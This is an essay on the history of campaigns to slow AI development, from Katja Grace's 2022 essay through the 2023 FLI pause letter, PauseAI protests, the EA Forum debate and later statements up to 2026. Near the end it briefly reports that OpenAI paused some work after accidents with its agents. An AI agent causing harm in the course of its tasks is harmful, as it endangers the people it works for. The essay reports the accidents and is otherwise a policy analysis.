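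A coalition of this kind had already won a fight in Congress in 2025. Republican leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, musicians, state attorneys general and AI safety organisations all objected, for different reasons, and in July the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. All of these groups wanted states to remain free to pass AI laws, so they didn't have to agree about extinction or about what a good law would contain. This fits Grace's view that people can obstruct something without understanding it in the same way, although the coalition blocked a ban on state regulation and didn't slow AI itself.

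Writing a law took more agreement. In September 2025 California passed one that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The federal proposal could have prevented the state from enforcing it. Barnett had expected chances to regulate AI openly to prevent catastrophe, and this was one. But the law requires disclosure and doesn't limit training, so it falls far short of the slowdown that his friends had hoped the artists would help them get.

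## How is the debate connected to the 2023 pause letters and pause campaigns?

Three months after Grace asked people who fear AI to think about slowing it down, a much larger group signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training bigger models. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI dated the letter 22 March 2023, but somebody shared it on social media before the institute was ready. Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of signatures in a Fortune article on 29 March, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*.

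The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

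### The spring and summer of 2023

Vox had taken up the idea slightly earlier, publishing Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI* (2023) on 20 March. A passage quoted in holo.mg's *Safety First! Sigal Samuel Argues for Slowing Down the AI Arms Race* (2023) compares slowing AI progress to quarantine, which slowed the spread of covid so that hospitals could cope. Samuel wanted to prevent a spike in AI progress that society couldn't adapt to.

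Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board, told Vox that the popular story of an AI arms race with China was flawed. According to CSET's *The case for slowing down AI*, her point was that a race is won by whoever finishes first, and AI doesn't work that way.

Yudkowsky asked for far more than FLI did. His essay appeared in Time the same week the letter was published, as The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* noted. He hadn't signed the letter, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his plan, governments would track graphics processors, cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved.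 They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The falling limit accounts for improving algorithms, a problem that the FLI letter leaves open. If better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, the limit has to fall by two thirds a year to keep the strongest legal system at the same level. After five years it would be 243 times lower, and inspectors would have to watch many more computers.

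LessWrong users who had recently argued about whether slowing AI was a taboo subject were now comparing proposals for how to do it. On 30 March Cleo Nardo proposed a target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold, for growth in the largest training runs. By 14 April Nardo had posted a list of other people's requests for a slowdown or halt, according to LessWrong's page on the subject.

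Three days later Zach Stein-Perlman began posting *Slowing AI* (2023), the clearest continuation of Grace's essay. Grace had asked for more thinking about slowdown, and her organisation, AI Impacts, supported the series. Stein-Perlman also thanked her for her help with it. He argued that some ways of slowing AI would be bad and others great, so "slowing AI" was often a poor name for the real goal. He wanted to slow the riskiest work and lengthen "crunch time", the period just before AI becomes dangerous. In his reading list, he warned that there was little research on whether or how to slow AI, and that nobody was an expert on it. He also suspected that people who chose to write about the subject were unusually optimistic about it.

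Street campaigns began at about the same time. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring, and in May the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI wants a treaty to stop anyone from training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. By October it was organising an international protest, which Joseph Miller discussed on LessWrong in "The International PauseAI Protest: Activism under uncertainty".

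A later group, Stop AI, wanted a permanent ban on AGI and blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. An October 2024 post explaining why it did this had −16 points on LessWrong by April 2025. Readers may have disliked the post as much as the tactic, but the score suggests that a forum could come to support a slowdown without approving of everything people did to achieve it.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement contained no request to slow AI development, so a lab leader could sign it without changing any plans.

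### The EA Forum debate

In September 2023 the EA Forum held a debate on whether to push for a pause. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire. Quintin Pope feared that it would concentrate control of AI in fewer hands. David Manheim thought nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause, and wanted governments to build international oversight that could stop dangerous systems later. Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American organisation, argued for taking the case for a pause to the public.

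Grace had not tried to answer the fear that AI research would never restart after a pause. Nine months later, Matthew Barnett made that fear one of the main arguments against a pause. He warned that a body powerful enough to enforce a pause worldwide might keep it going indefinitely, or become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

Jeffrey Heninger, who had studied nuclear power and geoengineering for AI Impacts, replied that countries have stopped a technology in one industry through bans or crushing regulation while the rest of society carried on. None of them needed a world government. His precedents suggest that a pause is politically possible, but they involve large reactors or visible experiments. Barnett's fear becomes more reasonable the longer a pause lasts, because better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on less hardware, so enforcement has to become more intrusive. It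 is a much weaker objection to a six-month pause enforced by inspecting a few very large data centres.

### How the letter compares with Grace's essay

FLI used several of the means on Grace's list and ignored others.

| Grace's list, December 2022 | FLI's letter, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Get labs to stop even if they aren't persuaded, for instance through public criticism | Yes, by asking in public and calling on governments if labs refuse |
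| Warn the public | Yes |
| Organise labs to agree on precautions | Yes, through shared protocols and outside audits |
| Move effort from large, poorly understood systems to understanding them | Yes, by making existing systems safer and easier to interpret |
| Reduce the compute available for AI | Partly, by tracking large pools of compute |
| Publish less, or change how scientists get credit | No |
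| Decline to advance AI oneself | No |

The letter also narrowed a range of options to one specific request, with a threshold, a minimum length for the pause, and a fallback if labs refused. Grace had mentioned regulation as one possible means, but hadn't proposed that governments halt a whole class of training.

The threshold was hard to apply because "more powerful than GPT-4" isn't a measurement, as critics of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pointed out within days. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4, so a rival that wanted to stay below the threshold would have had to guess it. Governments could have solved this by choosing a number, but they would still have needed to lower it over time as training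 algorithms became more efficient, which is why Yudkowsky proposed a falling limit.

Six months is also short. In the worked example from the overhang discussion, where half of normal progress continues during a pause, a six-month pause delays AI by three months and ends with a twofold jump in effective compute. FLI admitted in its answers that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter said that the protocols should make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but not that labs must keep waiting until such protocols existed. Somebody who thinks alignment will take decades would get little from the delay itself and would have to value the pause mainly as a first step.

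The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also had broader reasons for delay than Grace, whose essay was about extinction. In its letter, FLI asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the internet with propaganda and take all the jobs, as well as whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In a newsletter of 31 March, it gave its key message as "Our societies need time to adapt", which is closer to Samuel's comparison with quarantine than to Grace's argument that an unaligned superintelligence would be useless to its makers. These broader reasons made the letter easier to sign for people who worried about jobs but not extinction. LessWrong readers had been arguing about this kind of alliance since December.

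Both documents point to human cloning and the genetic modification of people as technologies society has held back. FLI added gain-of-function research, a strange choice given that Grace's commenters had cited it as proof that governments won't restrain even an obviously dangerous field. FLI and Grace also both cited the Asilomar conference. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds*, she explained that the scientists were alarmed because some of them were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and spreads between people. The moratorium went ahead even though many of their colleagues objected. Grace said it was unclear how dangerous the experiments really were, so Asilomar is stronger evidence that scientists can pause than that this pause was justified.

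### Old objections and a new one

Critics of the letter revived the race objection almost immediately. In its answers to common questions, FLI replied that nobody wins by building a powerful AI that may be uncontrollable, the same idea as Grace's suicide race. It added that six months wasn't long enough for other countries to catch up. This second reply works only for a short pause and weakens with each extension, so anyone who hoped that six months would lead to six years still had to answer the objection.

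Grace had heard a subtler version of this argument, applied to companies. If labs delayed releasing models, the leading one might earn less and lose some of its advantage. It would then be under more pressure to hurry just before AGI, when a pause might do the most good. She doubted that a lab on the verge of enormous power would choose the right moment to stop, or stop for long. She thought a successful six-month pause might well be longer than any a leading company would take voluntarily at that point.

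Grace had also heard people apply the overhang objection to the letter, worrying that not building GPT-5 would only hide progress. She told her interviewers that a "whole new crop of arguments" like this one had appeared since her essay, and that she knew of no good written account of them.

She signed the letter anyway, reasoning that if it failed but got a lot of attention, it could still help the next attempt. Its drafters might have had to worry that an ignored letter would make a pause look hopeless, but by the time she saw it they had already decided to go ahead, and she only had to decide whether to give it more support. This was a sensible way to decide, but it means her signature is little evidence of whether she would have chosen six months, or GPT-4, as the terms.

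The objection that calling for a slowdown would alienate people working on AI was less prominent in 2023. The Future of Life Institute said it believed the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, so a joint commitment would help them.

FLI's letter drew criticism from a group that had hardly figured in the 2022 debate. The letter's first reference is to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, responded that the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing and exaggerated what AI could do. Grace hadn't needed to answer this objection, because she was writing for people who already feared AGI. FLI replied that one could care about both present and future harms. That is true in principle, but a pause on larger models does little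 about an existing system that discriminates or spreads falsehoods, so these critics had a practical reason to want something else.

### Did the essay help cause the campaigns?

The best evidence of a direct connection is in the essay's acknowledgements. Grace thanked Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, two of FLI's founders, among nearly thirty people who had discussed the subject with her or encouraged her, so at least some of FLI's leaders had been in contact with her about the essay or its subject before December 2022. But she also thanked Barnett and Rohin Shah, who both had serious doubts about slowing AI, so the list doesn't show whom she persuaded. Aguirre and Tallinn may have influenced her, or all three may have been thinking along the same lines.

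The letter offers little support for the idea. It cites Bostrom, Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith, another of the people Grace thanked, but nothing by Grace or AI Impacts. This isn't decisive, since its references mostly support claims about the risk and an open letter doesn't have to credit the people who inspired it. Still, AI Impacts' survey of researchers would have been an obvious source. FLI says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations it doesn't name. Grace ran an AI organisation, but she talked about the letter as something other people had written.

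The shared example of Asilomar also has a simpler explanation than Grace's influence. FLI held its own conference there in 2017, where participants agreed on a set of AI principles that the letter quotes.

Samuel's Vox article more closely echoes Grace's essay, which is subtitled "Averting doom by not building the doom machine", by suggesting not building the doom machine. So Grace's essay probably reached Vox, though that doesn't mean FLI got the idea from her or Samuel.

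A second explanation, which fits the timing much better, is that everyone was reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4. FLI set its threshold at GPT-4, cited two publications about it, and complained of what labs had done in "recent months". Murray, writing for the University of California, places the letter after ChatGPT's first 100 million users and the Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist to leave his wife. Samuel also began with Microsoft. Without those products, a pause letter might have appeared later, but it would have been a different letter, and far fewer journalists would have covered it.

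New models don't explain why people asked for a pause, though. They could have asked only for audits, liability rules or more money for safety research, all of which the letter also requests. Somebody had to think a pause was a reasonable request, and in the AI safety community that had recently been a minority view. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* was posted when, as its writer recalled a year later, most people considered slowdown impossible or undesirable, partly for reasons that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

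Grace's essay may have helped to change this. The LessWrong reviewer who later ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 guessed that it had been "very" influential, and recalled changing strategy around the time it came out, as many others did. EA Forum moderators highlighted the post, and the person who selected it thought more people should read its list of ordinary ways to slow AI. A later writer on the forum called the essay "seminal" and said that slowing AI had since become a far more popular position there.

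These judgements come from people close to the debate, who are well placed to notice a change of mood but also likely to overrate a post they all read. The reviewer had seen an early draft and admitted that the essay's influence was hard to measure. ChatGPT had come out only three weeks before the essay, so either could have caused a change "around that time".

The third possibility is that the essay simply came first. Grace's interviewers said that it had "preempted" the letter, which may mean no more than that. It wasn't the first call of its kind. In June 2021, the writer Erik Hoel had called for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, named after the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and in April 2022 lc had asked for organised outreach. Yudkowsky's demand grew out of his own pessimism about alignment. Meindertsma has said that he became worried after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*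 (2014).

The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. GPT-4's release largely determined when the letter appeared and who would listen to it, while Grace's essay probably made safety researchers more willing to support a pause when the chance came. Stein-Perlman, whom Grace had thanked in December, posted the letter on the EA Forum within hours of its publication. But shared acquaintances and suggestive timing don't prove influence, and nothing published shows that the essay affected FLI's decision to write the letter or Meindertsma's decision to found PauseAI. Drafts of the letter or an account from Aguirre or Tallinn could change that.

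### What the labs did

No major lab announced a pause in response to the letter. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. OpenAI may therefore have done what FLI asked for a while, but it had its own reasons and nobody verified it. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk signed the letter in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November.

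This outcome supports the commenters who doubted that voluntary appeals would work. But it only partly tests Grace's proposal, because she had suggested many smaller measures, while FLI asked competing companies for a large one at short notice. Public opposition was not the obstacle, since a poll that a LessWrong user posted on 5 April found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause.

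When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk and listed what had happened since, including a stronger draft of Europe's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter got enormous coverage and may have helped with all of these. But as with the case for Grace's influence, the list doesn't show that the letter caused them, because ChatGPT had given politicians plenty of reasons to hold hearings anyway.

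In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a policy close to one of the letter's smaller proposals. The order let officials track the largest runs but did not stop any. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### How the demands changed

After the labs ignored the deadline, FLI asked for laws. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for three specific American policies on present and future harms. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 (though FLI's own list of letters dates it 22 September), again called for a stop, this time a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Governments would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably".

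The 2023 letter specified a model and a length of time. The 2025 statement set conditions instead of a length of time, so it is much closer to Grace's third kind of slowdown, a halt on some work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. It also asks people to give up something nobody has built yet, which should be easier than giving up a product they already use. The institute's list at one point showed 31,810 signatures for the letter and 134,015 for the statement.

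However, dropping the model and the deadline made the request harder to enforce. A lab can truthfully say that its next model isn't superintelligent, and then say the same of the one after. As a commenter on Grace's essay had argued, each step looks safe until one turns out to be dangerous. A ban on the final system therefore needs a rule about the systems that lead up to it. The statement has no such rule, which may also be why so many people could agree to it.

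In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which a broader coalition demanded that AI strengthen people instead of replacing them and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Senator Bernie Sanders has brought Tegmark and David Krueger, another researcher thanked in Grace's essay, to Capitol Hill to discuss AI risk with two Chinese experts. Pekingnology reported that the panel wanted the United States and China to look for ways to cooperate and to stop treating AI as just another contest. By autumn 2026 employees of AI companies and the head of Anthropic had also called for a slower pace, and OpenAI had paused some of its work after accidents with its agents. The accidents are a more obvious cause of those pauses than anything campaigners had said.

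### What Grace has said since

Grace didn't become a straightforward campaigner. In a 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, she said the question most on her mind was still whether slowing AI was a good idea, and what form it should take. Slowing training might have quite different effects from slowing releases. If labs kept training but released less, the public would see less of what AI could do while the danger kept growing.

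Grace had become more confident about trying for a pause early. One interviewer worried that campaigners would use up people's trust on a pause that turned out to be unnecessary, and have none left when it mattered. Grace compared asking for a pause to placing a bet, because campaigners would gain trust if events showed they were right to worry. She expected AI to go on looking frightening. An early pause would also be practice, since people who had paused once could no longer call it impossible. And it would come before particular companies stood to make a lot of money the following year by continuing.

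The bet could still fail. If a pause ended and nothing bad happened, some people would conclude that it had worked and others that it had been pointless, and it would be hard to tell who was right.

Her boldest suggestion was that the United States might slow down a lot without waiting for a deal. Giving up an advantage would be much stronger evidence of fear than a speech about risk, so China might start to worry too. She called this a "wild proposal" that somebody should explore. In her third game, it could work if China already thought doom fairly likely and was building only because it expected America to build. But with her original payoffs, a government that put the chance of doom below 45 per cent would build alone. The American slowdown would therefore have to change China's estimate of the danger as well as its expectations about America.

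In April 2026 Grace was still working on that problem of belief. She had moved on from asking her friends to consider a slowdown, and was using her comparison to a race for Trojan horses to try to persuade other people that hurrying might not be in their own interest.
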